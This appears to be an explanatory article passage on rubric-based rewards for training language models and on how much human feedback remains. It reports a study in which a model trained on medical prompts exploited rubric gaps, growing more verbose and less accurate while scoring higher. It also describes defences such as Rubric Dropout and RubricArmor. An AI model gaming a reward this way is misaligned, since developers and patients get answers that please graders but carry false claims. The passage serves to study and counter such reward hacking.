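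A better judge doesn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves something out. The four criteria about fever don't penalise an answer for adding that antibiotics cure most fevers, which is false. Mahmoud and colleagues found this fault on a large scale after training a model on medical prompts with the stronger judge. When leading models judged the answers with the rubric, they chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they chose the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a scale of 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher than the original's for completeness, but nearly three points lower for conciseness and almost one point lower for factual accuracy.

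The likely reason is that rubrics mostly reward including things. In the rubrics used for training, 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than to foresee all the ways an answer could go wrong. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain with different weights. They also ran each setup only once, and AI models made all the overall judgements.

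Gunjal and colleagues found that removing model-written criteria about what to avoid made no difference to their results. They also suggested that anticipating a model's mistakes takes human intuition and expertise. If so, experts might add most by writing this kind of criteria, but the study didn't test the effect of removing expert-written ones.

Developers can also make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the model can't rely on satisfying the same criteria every time. It scores all answers to one prompt on the same criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. Ignoring 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. Rubrics can also make up for a weakness of automatic checks, which give full marks to a correct answer even when the reasoning behind it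 is bad. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes maths rubrics that penalise such reasoning, and an experiment in which combining rubrics with automatic checks worked better than using either alone.

### How much human feedback remains

Training language models probably takes fewer human ratings than it did in 2022. In Lee and colleagues' tests, AI labels matched human ones at less than a tenth of the cost. DeepSeek even used AI judgements to train its reward model for helpfulness. People wrote only a small part of Llama 3's multilingual training data. Rubrics written by a model worked as well as physicians' rubrics when the model had a good answer to work from.

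Arguably, human work is also moving to tasks only experts can do. Someone has to supply the good answer, the hard problem with a known solution, or the list of mistakes a doctor would notice, so recruitment has moved towards professionals. But some of the remaining work doesn't need an expert. The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI look partly for faults of tone, which most attentive readers can notice.

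Both cases can be right, because the share of examples written by people can fall while their number grows. If a developer goes from 10,000 fine-tuning examples, all written by people, to a million, of which people write 2.4%, the number of human examples rises from 10,000 to 24,000. Counting examples can also mislead, because a rubric that took a doctor an hour to write may be used to grade thousands of answers, while a comparison that took a minute gives the reward model one pair to train on.

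The people making these arguments often have an interest in them. *Rubrics as Rewards* and the study of how models exploit rubrics both came from researchers at Scale AI, which sells expert data. Mercor and its competitors benefit if developers believe that expert work is the bottleneck. These interests are a reason to treat the companies' forecasts of demand with caution, but they don't make the experiments wrong. The finding that model-written rubrics can match those written by physicians even goes against Scale AI's interest. Developers may also like to present their methods as needing little human labour.

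For models released in 2026, the evidence about human feedback is mostly indirect. Contractors' accounts and leaked documents show that people still rate answers and write rubrics, but not how much of the final reward comes from their work. Better evidence would be the hours people spent on each task and a comparison with a model trained without their contribution. DeepSeek's paper is unusually detailed but still leaves the question open, because its table of training costs lists $10,000 for creating fine-tuning data, which covers computing time but not the annotators who rewrote and checked the answers.
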